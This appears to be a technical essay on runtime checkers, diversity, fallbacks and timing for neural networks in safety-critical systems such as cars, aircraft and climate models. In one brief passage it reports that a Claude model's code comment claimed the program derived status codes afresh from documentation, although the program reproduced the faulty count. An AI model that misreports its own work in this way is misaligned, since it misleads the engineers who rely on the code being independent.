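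A single round of checks may be enough to compare checkers. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) tested 144 pairs of language models, with one model solving problems and the other checking the answers. Results from one round predicted which pairs gained most from retrying, and the predictions were better for a limit of ten attempts than for a limit of three. These results don't show what share of the answers accepted on the third or fourth attempt are wrong. The engineer needs that share to set the limit, because retrying should stop before the first attempt where it exceeds 1/(1 + λ).

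## Can the model and the checker fail together?

The calculations so far treat p_a, the probability of a false acceptance, as constant. During a common-mode failure, such as when the aircraft's camera mount slips, p_a can be close to 1 for as long as the cause lasts. A test under normal conditions would not reveal this.

The checker and the network usually fail for different reasons, because a programmer wrote the checker from a specification instead of training it on data. The checker works the same way over terrain that was absent from the training images, and it may be short enough for engineers to review every line or prove that it meets its specification.

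But the network and the checker still depend on many of the same things. The aircraft's speed check, for example, would accept all of these errors:

| What they share | What goes wrong | Why the checker accepts the result |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The camera freezes and keeps sending the same image | The estimated position stays the same, so the implied speed is zero |
| Constant | A settings file gives half the true number of metres per pixel | Every distance and speed comes out at half its true value |
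| Specification | It names an outdated map grid | Every position is off by the same amount, which doesn't affect the speed |
| Assumption | The developers expect every flight to start at one airfield | On a flight from elsewhere, the network mistakes the terrain for the country around that airfield, where the checker also starts |
| Hardware | A memory fault overwrites each new estimate with the old one | The implied speed is zero |

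Shared sensor processing has caused at least one accident. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) cites a 2008 Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, which was caused by a poor algorithm for removing spikes from the data on the wing's angle to the airflow. Airbus uses differently written programs for flight control, but this algorithm had no differently written backup.

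### Two routes to the same wrong number

In *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent*, Rovai (2026) traces in detail a common-mode failure between two pieces of ordinary code that checked each other. The case involved no learned model.

CelesTrak and GCAT are public catalogues of the objects that people have put into orbit. Rovai's program counted the places where the catalogues had gaps or contradicted each other, and computed every count by two routes. One used Python on the source files. The other turned the data into a graph of 2.3 million statements and searched it with a query language. The program reported an error if the routes disagreed. They agreed on all seven counts, three of which were wrong:

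| What the program counted | Both routes | Later value | Cause of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects that only one catalogue lists as still in orbit | 932 | 220 | Misread status codes |
| Objects missing from GCAT | 900 | 622 | The program never loaded one of GCAT's main files |
| Lost objects that CelesTrak doesn't mark as lost | 1,104 | 1,094 | Rovai had overlooked a CelesTrak field |

The largest error came from a list of codes that meant an object was gone. Both routes imported this list and treated every other code as "in orbit". But a GCAT code identifies the event that ended one phase of a flight. For example, the Gemini 8 spacecraft docked with a target vehicle and later landed. GCAT's record ends at the docking and CelesTrak's at the landing, so both routes counted a false contradiction. Docking and attachment codes accounted for 500 of the 932 objects. If the program had left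 objects with unlisted codes unclassified, it would have counted 208 objects, all of them real contradictions.

Another program validated the graph and returned 3,564 results, exactly the sum of six of the counts. The totals had to match because the program selected the same items from the same graph, so the match didn't confirm that the counts were right.

Rovai found the errors on a second look at the data, after the results "felt thin", and then automated three checks based on that review. The first correction had reduced the 932 to 261 but introduced a new mistake, which made it possible to test the checks on an error that nobody knew about when they were written:

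| Check | Original program | First correction |
|---|---|---|
| Does every status code have a category? | Found nine codes without one | Missed the new mistake, because every code had a category, even if it was the wrong one |
| What do the unexplained disagreements consist of? | Showed the 500 docking and attachment cases | Showed 44 suspicious cases, which Rovai read as confirmation |
| Has the program loaded every file that the source lists? | Found the missing file | Missed another file, because the check covered only the main catalogues |

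The correction had treated explosions and collisions as the end of an object. But GCAT often continues the record with a fragment, and an object can survive a collision. GCAT lists Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251, which collided in 2009, as still in orbit. Removing 42 spurious contradictions from the original 261 and adding one that had been missed gives 220. A line-by-line reading of GCAT's definitions revealed the mistake, and a file of flight histories that the program had never loaded confirmed it.

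This is one incident, so it can't show how often such failures happen. Rovai recommends listing every definition that both routes import and comparing each one with the original source. For a learned model, the list should also include the conventions people followed when labelling the training data, which wouldn't appear in any import statement.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

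Programmers can make the same mistake without sharing any code. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested the assumption behind N-version programming, that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each program read simulated radar reflections and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers ran the programs on a million random cases and compared 241 results per case with those of a heavily tested reference program.

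The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07 per cent. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if the failures had been independent. On two of those cases, eight programs failed. One program from Virginia failed on 323 cases, and one from California failed on all of them. Less than one shared failure would be expected for that pair if their failures were independent.

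Some of the shared mistakes concerned simple geometry. A program can test whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle at one of them is zero or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot one of these two angles. One of the affected programs failed in 231 cases for this reason, and another failed in 37 of the same cases.

Avižienis, who had helped to introduce N-version programming, and several of his former students at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) criticized the experiment for years. In 1990, Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered them:

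| Criticism | Reply |
|---|---|
| The programmers followed no rigorous process | Their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates |
| The 200 acceptance tests were too few | The students had already tested their programs, and the 200 cases only decided which programs could enter the experiment |
| A six-page specification left little room for different designs | It was short because it left out the algorithms, whereas UCLA's 64 pages prescribed them |
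| A later UCLA experiment found very few identical faults | Different faults can cause failures on the same input, and UCLA did not report a test for this |
| A vote gives a wrong result only if the wrong outputs are similar | A system that gives no answer has failed too |

The reply is persuasive about independence. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later analysed 20 other programs and reached the same conclusion. But the critics' point about dissimilar outputs has some merit when a system has a fallback, because comparing two different wrong answers exposes the problem and the fallback can take over.

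Voting reduced the average failure rate from 0.07 per cent of cases for single programs to 0.004 per cent for groups of three. But Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs. The average is therefore a poor predictor of any particular system's reliability.

### Why hard cases cause shared failures

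Littlewood and colleagues explain the shared failures with a model that Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published in 1985. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written program fails on input x. Two programs written independently both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

```
P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ
```

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, one program's failure suggests that the input is difficult, which makes the other program more likely to fail too.

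Suppose a model misreads 1 per cent of 900 clear invoices and 91 per cent of 100 faded ones, which is 10 per cent overall. If a second, independently built model has the same error rates, and the two models' errors are independent within each group, both will be wrong on about 8.3 per cent of the invoices, nearly all of them faded. If their errors were independent across all the invoices, both would be wrong on only 1 per cent.

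A component built by a different method may fail on different inputs. Suppose the other model misreads 91 per cent of a separate group of 100 handwritten invoices, but only 1 per cent of the rest, including the faded ones. Its overall error rate is still 10 per cent, but both models are now wrong on only 0.19 per cent of the invoices, which is lower than if their errors were independent. A checker in ordinary code can offer the same advantage if the errors it misses are mostly ones that the model seldom makes.

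### A checker that might be perfect

An engineer has to know how much two components' failures overlap to claim a failure rate for them together. This overlap is hard to measure when failures are rare. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming components fail independently at the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs.

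Littlewood and Rushby found a way around this for cases where one component is simple enough that it may contain no dangerous faults. Their example is the British nuclear power station Sizewell B, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody expects it to be perfect, and it was required to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. Because the backup is hard-wired and much simpler, engineers can ask how likely it is to have any fault that would ever make it fail, instead of how often it fails.

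Let p_A be the probability that the main system fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that the backup is imperfect. The argument has three steps:

1. Both systems can fail on a demand only if the main system fails and the backup is imperfect.
2. In the worst case, an imperfect backup fails every time the main system does.
3. Perfection is a property of the whole backup, so if p_A and p_B are known, a failure of the main system on one demand gives no further information about it.

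The probability that both fail is therefore at most p_A × p_B. If p_A is 1 in 1,000 and p_B is 1 in 100, the pair fails on at most 1 in 100,000 demands. We can't claim the same limit for two complex systems that fail on 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 demands, because the same hard demands may cause both to fail.

This can save a lot of testing. According to Littlewood and colleagues, it takes about 4,600 demands without a failure to show with 99 per cent confidence that a system fails on no more than 1 demand in 1,000. By the same calculation, it would take about 460,000 to show directly that it fails on no more than 1 in 100,000.

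The product leaves out causes that affect both systems, such as a misunderstood safety requirement. Seeing the main system fail in a test may make an engineer doubt the requirements, and therefore the backup as well. Littlewood and Rushby cover such causes with a separate probability C, and assume that both systems always fail when one is present:

```
P(both fail) ≤ C + p_A × p_B
```

They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a plausible and cautious value for C. This doubles the bound in the example to 2 in 100,000. Making the backup ten times less likely to be imperfect would then reduce the bound only to 1.1 in 100,000, so the engineers would do better to look for common causes.

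The argument also applies to a model with a checker, since the system delivers a wrong output only if the model is wrong and the checker is imperfect. With re-runs, p_A is the probability that at least one attempt gives a wrong output. The bound doesn't cover false rejections, and experts estimate p_B, the probability that the checker is imperfect, by judgement rather than measurement. If the checker accepted even one dangerous output in testing, that would disprove the claim that it is perfect.

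The aircraft's speed check is a poor candidate. It accepts an estimate 30 metres too far east even if its code is flawless. If a 30-metre error is dangerous, the checker is certainly imperfect, so p_B is 1 and the bound is no better than the model's own error rate. A plan validator is a much better candidate if its stored rules describe the world correctly.

### A second model as the checker

Ordinary code can't recognize a pedestrian or read a sign, so some designers use a second model to check the first. Dmitriev and colleagues (2023), for example, built a runway-sign classifier from two dissimilar networks. Comparing the networks' answers can reveal one that is possible but wrong, whereas a format check can only reject impossible answers. Neither network can plausibly be perfect, so the engineer has to measure how often both are wrong on the same input.

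Judging by the coverage figures from Nagao and Machida's experiment at the University of Tsukuba, a different detector shared about half of the first detector's errors, and a newer detector from the same family as the first shared about three-quarters.

Suppose two networks are each wrong 10 per cent of the time, share half of their errors, and give the same answer whenever both are wrong. If one checks the other, p_a is 0.5 and p_r is about 0.06. The networks agree on 90 per cent of inputs, and 5.6 per cent of the answers they agree on are wrong. The invoice checker, with a p_a of 0.2, reduced the same initial error rate to 2.3 per cent. A second model is therefore most useful for errors that code can't test for, and a system can use both kinds of check.

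### Checkers written by language models

Language models have made it cheap to write checkers and alternative versions of a program. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started to experiment with writing many programs to one specification now that the cost has fallen. But code written by a language model may repeat the mistakes of the program it is supposed to check.

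*FlyCatcher* (Souza, Lou and colleagues, 2026) turns a project's existing tests into checkers that run alongside the software. One test for ZooKeeper, a widely used distributed system, adds a child to a node in a tree, removes it and confirms that the node has no children left. A language model used this test to write a checker that keeps its own list of each node's children. The checker updates the list after every addition or removal and compares it with what ZooKeeper returns.

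FlyCatcher produced 334 checkers from 400 tests, and 300 of them raised no false alarms when the full test suites ran. To see what the checkers could catch, the researchers made small changes to ZooKeeper's code. The checkers caught 26 of the 1,822 changes that the original tests had missed. That understates their value, because many of the missed changes didn't affect the software's behaviour, including 18 of the 30 that the researchers inspected.

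Souza and colleagues hide the code of the functions under test from the language model when it writes a checker, so that the model can't copy that code. But the checker must still run on the existing software without raising an alarm during the validation tests. If it raises one, the model receives the error message and revises the checker. Suppose a program should close idle sessions after 30 minutes but closes them after 31, and no test is precise enough to detect the difference. A correct checker would raise an alarm, and the model might then revise it to accept 31 minutes. Removing the feedback isn't an easy solution, because only 48 checkers passed validation without it. Souza and colleagues don't measure how many checkers share a mistake with the software.

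Rovai measured this for the satellite program by giving three of Anthropic's Claude models the faulty code and asking them to write a second way to compute the count. Rovai asked for an independent method in some requests, forbade shared code in some, and included GCAT's definitions of the status codes in some. Of the 75 resulting programs, 72 returned the wrong count of 932. These included 29 of the 30 written with the definitions, and in one of those 29 the model claimed in the comments that the program derived the codes afresh from the documentation. Only one of the 75 would have exposed the fault, because it stopped and listed the codes that nobody had classified.

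The experiment covers one task and one family of models, which could not look up the missing flight histories. Every prompt also contained the faulty code. Verma found that language models tend to reproduce programs in their prompts, so a model given only the source documentation might do better.

A program that copies another's interpretation of the codes can look independent if its variable names and comments are different. Rovai therefore tested what each program computed, using an artificial catalogue in which every combination of a GCAT code and a CelesTrak status had a different number of objects (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on). Each total can arise in only one way, so a program that returns 13 must have counted the groups of 1, 4 and 8. If two programs return the same total on this catalogue, they interpret those codes identically, and comparing their results on the real data can't reveal a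 misread code.

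## What should a safety-critical system do when re-running fails or takes too long?

Suppose a car needs a new steering command within 100 milliseconds (ms) of each camera image. Its neural network takes 30 ms to produce a command, and the checker takes 5 ms to test it. Two attempts take 70 ms, which leaves up to 30 ms for a fallback. A third attempt would end at 105 ms, after the deadline.

To find the limit on attempts, the designer first subtracts the fallback's time from the deadline:

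```
most attempts = (deadline − fallback) / (one run + one check), rounded down
              = (100 − 30) / (30 + 5) = 2
```

A fallback that took 40 ms would leave time for only one attempt. Running the fallback on a second processor from the start would free all 100 ms for the network, but a third attempt still wouldn't fit. Changing the input also takes time. If brightening the image takes 5 ms, the second attempt ends at 75 ms and the fallback has 25 ms left.

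On average the car gets its command much sooner, after about 40 ms if the checker rejects one output in eight on each attempt. But the designer has to plan for the images on which both attempts fail.

The fallback also has to start at 70 ms if the second attempt hasn't finished. *A fault-tolerant scheduling algorithm for real-time periodic tasks with possible software faults* deals with a set of tasks that repeat at regular intervals. Each has a primary program that gives good results and a simpler alternate that is easy to verify. For every critical task, the algorithm guarantees that one of the two finishes in time.

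### How predictable is the time for one run?

A typical image network should take almost the same time to run on every image. In *Serving DNNs like Clockwork*, Gujarati, Alzayat and colleagues (2020) ran an image classifier 11 million times on a graphics processor that was doing nothing else. The 99.99th percentile running time was within 0.03 per cent of the median.

This predictability disappears when several runs share the processor. Running them at the same time completed up to 25 per cent more work, but made the slowest runs about 100 times slower. A car that starts on the next image while still retrying the last one could have this problem. Gujarati and colleagues' server, Clockwork, runs one request at a time on each graphics processor. It cancels a request before starting it if the request can't meet its deadline, and a retry loop can do the same with a retry that would finish too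 late.

The network is also only part of the system. *Understanding Time Variations of DNN Inference in Autonomous Driving* (2022) points out that the total delay from sensing to control varies noticeably because the sensor data and the computers' running times vary.

Even a million measurements can't prove that a slower run will never happen. Engineers instead analyse the code and the processor together to calculate a *worst-case execution time*, a limit that no run can exceed. Pearce, Yang and colleagues (2020) did this for a small network that drives a model racing car in *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems*. The car needs a command every 100 ms, and at top speed it travels 24 centimetres in that time.

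They translated the network into simple C code for Patmos, a processor whose timing is easy to analyse. The upper limit on the time for one run was 82.83 ms, so this car has no time for a second run. That figure requires fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number with a set number of decimal places. With ordinary floating-point arithmetic, the limit rose to over three seconds.

The same network ran much faster on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap general-purpose computer. The slowest of a million runs took 1.4 ms. At that speed there would be time for about 70 runs, but this isn't guaranteed. With TensorFlow Lite, a common program for running networks on small devices, the average run took 0.1 ms and the slowest took 2.3 ms. A designer who based the number of attempts on the average would allow far too many.

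Newer processors may make this choice easier. *MultiVic* (2025) describes a multicore processor that follows a schedule fixed in advance. Only its main memory has varying access times, so engineers have to assume the slowest access when planning the schedule.

Language models need a limit on the number of tokens in each answer, because a model that generates one token at a time takes about twice as long to write 1,000 tokens as 500. This limit bounds the worst-case time for each attempt, but it will also cut off some long answers that would have been right.

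### Which fallback?

| Fallback | Time needed | Works well when | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last accepted value | Almost none | The right answer changes slowly | The value gets more out of date with every rejection |
| Fixed safe value | Almost none | One action is safe in nearly every situation | The action causes harm in the remaining situations |
| Conventional program | Depends on the program | Ordinary code can do a simpler version of the job | The program is less accurate, or uses the same faulty sensor |
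| Human | Seconds to days | The decision can wait | The person is inattentive or doesn't understand the situation |

After a single rejection, the system can often reuse the last accepted value. In the aircraft example, the aircraft moves 60 metres from its last accepted position in one second. The program can improve the old estimate by assuming that the aircraft kept its course and speed, but the error will still grow if the checker keeps rejecting new estimates. The model racing car has even less margin, because its track is only 1.5 metres wide. After seven missed commands at top speed, it has travelled 1.7 metres with an old steering angle. A system that reuses old values needs a limit on their age.

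A fixed fallback value has to suit the output. A car can brake, although braking hard on a motorway may cause a rear-end collision. An aircraft has no safe position to assume, so its program should report that the position is unknown and let the autopilot use another source.

Falling back to a human works well for invoices, since a clerk can read a rejected one the next day, but badly for a fast-moving car. At 30 metres per second, a car travels 150 metres in the five seconds a driver might need to look up and take over, so it needs another fallback for that time.

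### The Simplex architecture

A *controller* is the part of a system that directs how a machine moves. The *Simplex architecture* combines a high-performance controller that is not fully verified with a simpler, verified one. A monitor selects which one controls the machine. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

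Engineers originally used Simplex to test new controllers safely on critical systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025). In 1983, Melliar-Smith reported a similar suggestion from NASA, which was to keep a validated flight-control program as a spare.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) emphasizes that the safe controller can be much less capable than the one it replaces. Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from flying into the ground, is an extreme case. Its safe controller performs only one predefined manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull (*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021).

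The checkers in earlier examples test an output. A Simplex monitor usually tests the state of the machine, to make sure that the safe controller could still take over. In a hypothetical example, a network drives a car at 20 metres per second towards a stationary lorry. The safe controller can only brake, at 5 metres per second squared. The monitor checks the distance every 100 ms, and the network can accelerate by at most 3 metres per second squared. The monitor calculates the worst that could happen before its next check:

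1. In 100 ms at full acceleration, the car travels 2.0 metres and reaches 20.3 metres per second.
2. Braking from that speed takes 20.3² / (2 × 5) = 41.2 metres.
3. The car therefore needs 43.2 metres in total.

If the lorry is 50 metres away, the network can stay in control until the next check, whatever commands it gives. At 43 metres, the monitor has to switch now, because by the next check the brakes might not be able to stop the car in time. The monitor can decide this without checking whether the network's latest command was right.

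Re-running uses up some of this distance. Suppose the car is allowed to continue with its previous command for another 35 ms while the network makes a second attempt. In the worst case, the car is still accelerating during that time, and the distance it needs rises to 44.4 metres. So the monitor has to switch 1.1 metres earlier than it would without the second attempt.

For simple machines, Nesti and colleagues recommend calculating the states from which the safe controller is certain to bring the machine back to balance, as they did for an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless a motor keeps correcting it. Another method, *reachability analysis*, estimates all the states the machine could reach from its present one. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* applies this to a vehicle on a track, which switches to the safe controller if the area it could reach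 overlaps an obstacle or the area another vehicle could reach. This calculation may be too slow for a small computer. For a wheeled robot, Nesti and colleagues used simple limits on quantities such as speed and distance from obstacles.

The system also needs a rule for when to switch back to the network. In the traditional design, the safe controller stays in control permanently after a switch, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019). The paper's own design can return control to the network and retrain it to correct its behaviour. Switching back too readily can make the machine unstable. If the car switched to braking at 43 metres and back to the network at 44, it might alternate between them several times a second. A common remedy is to set the two thresholds far apart, such as braking at 43 metres and returning to the network at 60.

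The safe controller can't help if the same failure stops both controllers. Nesti and colleagues therefore divide one chip into two isolated parts. The network runs under Linux in one part. The sensors, motors, monitor and safe controller depend on the other part, which runs a simpler operating system with predictable timing. If Linux crashes or the network misses a deadline, the monitor switches to the safe controller. Tests on the pendulum and the robot supported the design, though both parts would still fail if the chip lost power.

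Some tasks have no backup controller that engineers can verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace this verification. The proof of safety then depends on the checks, so the backup can also be a learned model. In one case study, a group of simulated F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks avoids collisions even though the networks sometimes give unsafe commands.

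Simplex can also protect perception. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes a design that lets the learned and safe parts exchange information, instead of keeping the safe part idle until the system switches to it.

### Recomputing the answer by conventional means

Sometimes the fallback is the program that the network replaced. Engineers use the network because it is faster or needs less energy, and they can still run the original program when the network's answer looks wrong.

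*Rumba* (Khudia, Zamirai and colleagues, 2015) checks and corrects the outputs of approximate accelerators, circuits that save energy by giving answers that are only roughly right. Earlier systems either didn't monitor quality or checked a small sample of the outputs, which often missed large errors. Rumba uses models that need little computation to predict the error in the accelerator's outputs, and the main processor recomputes those with large predicted errors. This is practical because many such jobs consist of separate pieces, such as the blocks of an image, and the processor can redo one piece without repeating the others.

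Rumba cut the output error by a factor of 2.1 and kept the gain in speed, but the energy saving fell from 3.2 times to 2.2 times. A job that uses 100 units of energy on the main processor would therefore use about 31 on the unchecked accelerator and about 45 with Rumba.

*Neural network approach for robust and fast calculation of physical processes* (Krasnopolsky, Fox-Rabinovitz and colleagues, 2008) describes a similar system for climate simulation. A climate model divides the atmosphere into a grid and repeatedly calculates how sunlight heats the air at each grid point. The system uses a neural network, called an *emulator*, trained to imitate this calculation about 20 times faster. The emulator was usually accurate, but it made rare large errors in conditions that its training data hardly covered. In a simulation of several decades, such errors have many chances to occur, and each can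 affect the rest of the simulation.

Their *compound parameterization* contains the original calculation, the emulator and a quality check. For each grid point:

1. A second network looks at the same input and predicts how large the emulator's error will be.
2. If the predicted error is at most 0.5 degrees per day, the system uses the emulator.
3. Otherwise, it runs the original calculation and saves the input and result, which can later serve to retrain the emulator.

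The table gives errors in calculated heating, in degrees per day, on a year of test data. The system rejected less than 1 per cent of the emulator's outputs:

| | Emulator alone | With the check and recalculation |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error (root mean square) | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Typical error at the lowest level | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Largest negative error | −46.1 | −9.2 |
| Largest positive error | 13.6 | 9.5 |

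The typical error hardly changed, because most outputs were already good. The worst errors shrank, but the check still missed some large ones, possibly because an input unlike the training data can cause errors in the second network as well.

In 50-year simulations, the system used the original calculation for about 0.05 to 0.1 per cent of grid points in most time steps, and for less than 0.6 per cent in every step. The check also prevented a rise in the emulator's error, which without it doubled from 0.07 to 0.14 degrees per day between the 24th and 25th years.

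Krasnopolsky and colleagues considered simple statistical tests for the check, but rejected them because they raised too many false alarms. A false alarm in this system does no harm to accuracy, since the original calculation replaces a good answer with another good one. But it wastes time. If the emulator is s times as fast as the original and the system recalculates a share f of the answers, then, leaving out the time for the check itself,

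```
overall speed-up = 1 / (1/s + f)
```

With s = 20, recalculating 0.1 per cent of the answers reduces the speed-up to 19.6, and recalculating 10 per cent reduces it to 6.7.

False alarms matter even more when the emulator is very fast. The same researchers tried an emulator of how ocean waves exchange energy that is about 100,000 times as fast as the exact calculation. Recalculating just 0.1 per cent of the answers would reduce the speedup to about 990 times.

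The wave simulation was unusable without a check. Small errors accumulated until the waves no longer resembled the training data, and they failed to grow in a strong wind. To check each result, a second network estimated the input from the emulator's output. If the estimate differed too much from the real input, the system used the exact calculation instead. With this check, the waves grew realistically over 24 simulated hours, and a stricter check made them more accurate. The test covered only a simple case with uniform wind.

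A weather model can also use a physical quantity as a warning sign. *Compound Parameterization to Improve the Accuracy of Radiation Emulator* describes a design that estimates the emulator's uncertainty from cloud cover. This design had the lowest error in simulations that included extreme floods.

### Another run or the fallback?

Re-running the climate emulator wouldn't help, because the same input would give the same heating rates and a slightly changed input would still be unlike the training data. The system instead falls back on the original calculation, which doesn't depend on the training data. That calculation is slow, but the system needs it so rarely that the delay hardly matters.

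The choice is less obvious when another run has a real chance of success. Suppose the fallback always gives a right answer at cost F, another attempt costs r, and the checker accepts its output with probability s. A share q of those accepted outputs is wrong, and each wrong answer costs L. Using the fallback at once costs F. Trying again first costs r + s × q × L + (1 − s) × F on average, so it is the better choice if

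```
r < s × (F − q × L)
```

In the example with clear and faded invoices, the checker accepted 55 per cent of second readings, and 20 per cent of those were wrong. If a clerk costs £1 per invoice and a model run costs 1p, a second attempt is worth making if a wrong reading costs less than about £4.90. For a third attempt, the limit falls to about £1.70, because 57 per cent of accepted third readings were wrong.

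This calculation assumes that there is time for both a re-run and the fallback. With a hard deadline, the system must reserve time for the fallback, however likely a re-run is to succeed, and can use only the remaining time for re-runs. In the steering example, a second attempt uses none of the reserved time and may well be worth making, but that option isn't available for the model racing car on Patmos.

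### What a car safety standard can support

ISO 26262 is the main international standard for preventing dangerous malfunctions in the electronics of road vehicles. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, count 83 methods in its part on software, including six for detecting errors and four for handling them. The standard recommends each method more or less strongly depending on the risk. (Their counts predate the second edition, which appeared in December 2018.)

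The standard relies mainly on verification and testing, and it assumes that developers can specify completely what each component should do. Salay and Czarnecki calculated how much of this remains usable when that assumption fails, giving more weight to strongly recommended methods:

| Component | Verification methods that apply | Testing methods that apply |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret how it works | 50% | 52% |
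| A specification, but nobody can interpret how it works | 26% | 97% |

A network that recognizes pedestrians is hard to verify because it lacks a complete specification and is hard to interpret. A speed limit or a braking program has neither problem, so engineers can verify it by the usual methods. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes a school of thought that builds on this difference. In this view, engineers should concentrate verification on the monitor, the switch and the safe controller, so that a regulator could certify a system whose main controller doesn't meet current standards.

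This argument supports monitoring and fallback but not re-running the network, because a second run uses the same component that engineers were unable to verify. Re-running may reduce how often the system needs the fallback, which improves comfort or accuracy, but the case for safety has to hold even if every re-run fails.

The kind of error also matters. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a flipped bit in the car's processor, which a re-run may correct. A network that mistakes an overturned lorry for a bridge is working as its developers built it. Such performance limits fall under a separate standard on the safety of the intended functionality, which was still in development when Salay and Czarnecki wrote. They note that it addressed these limits through hazard analysis and vehicle tests, but set no specific requirements for software development.
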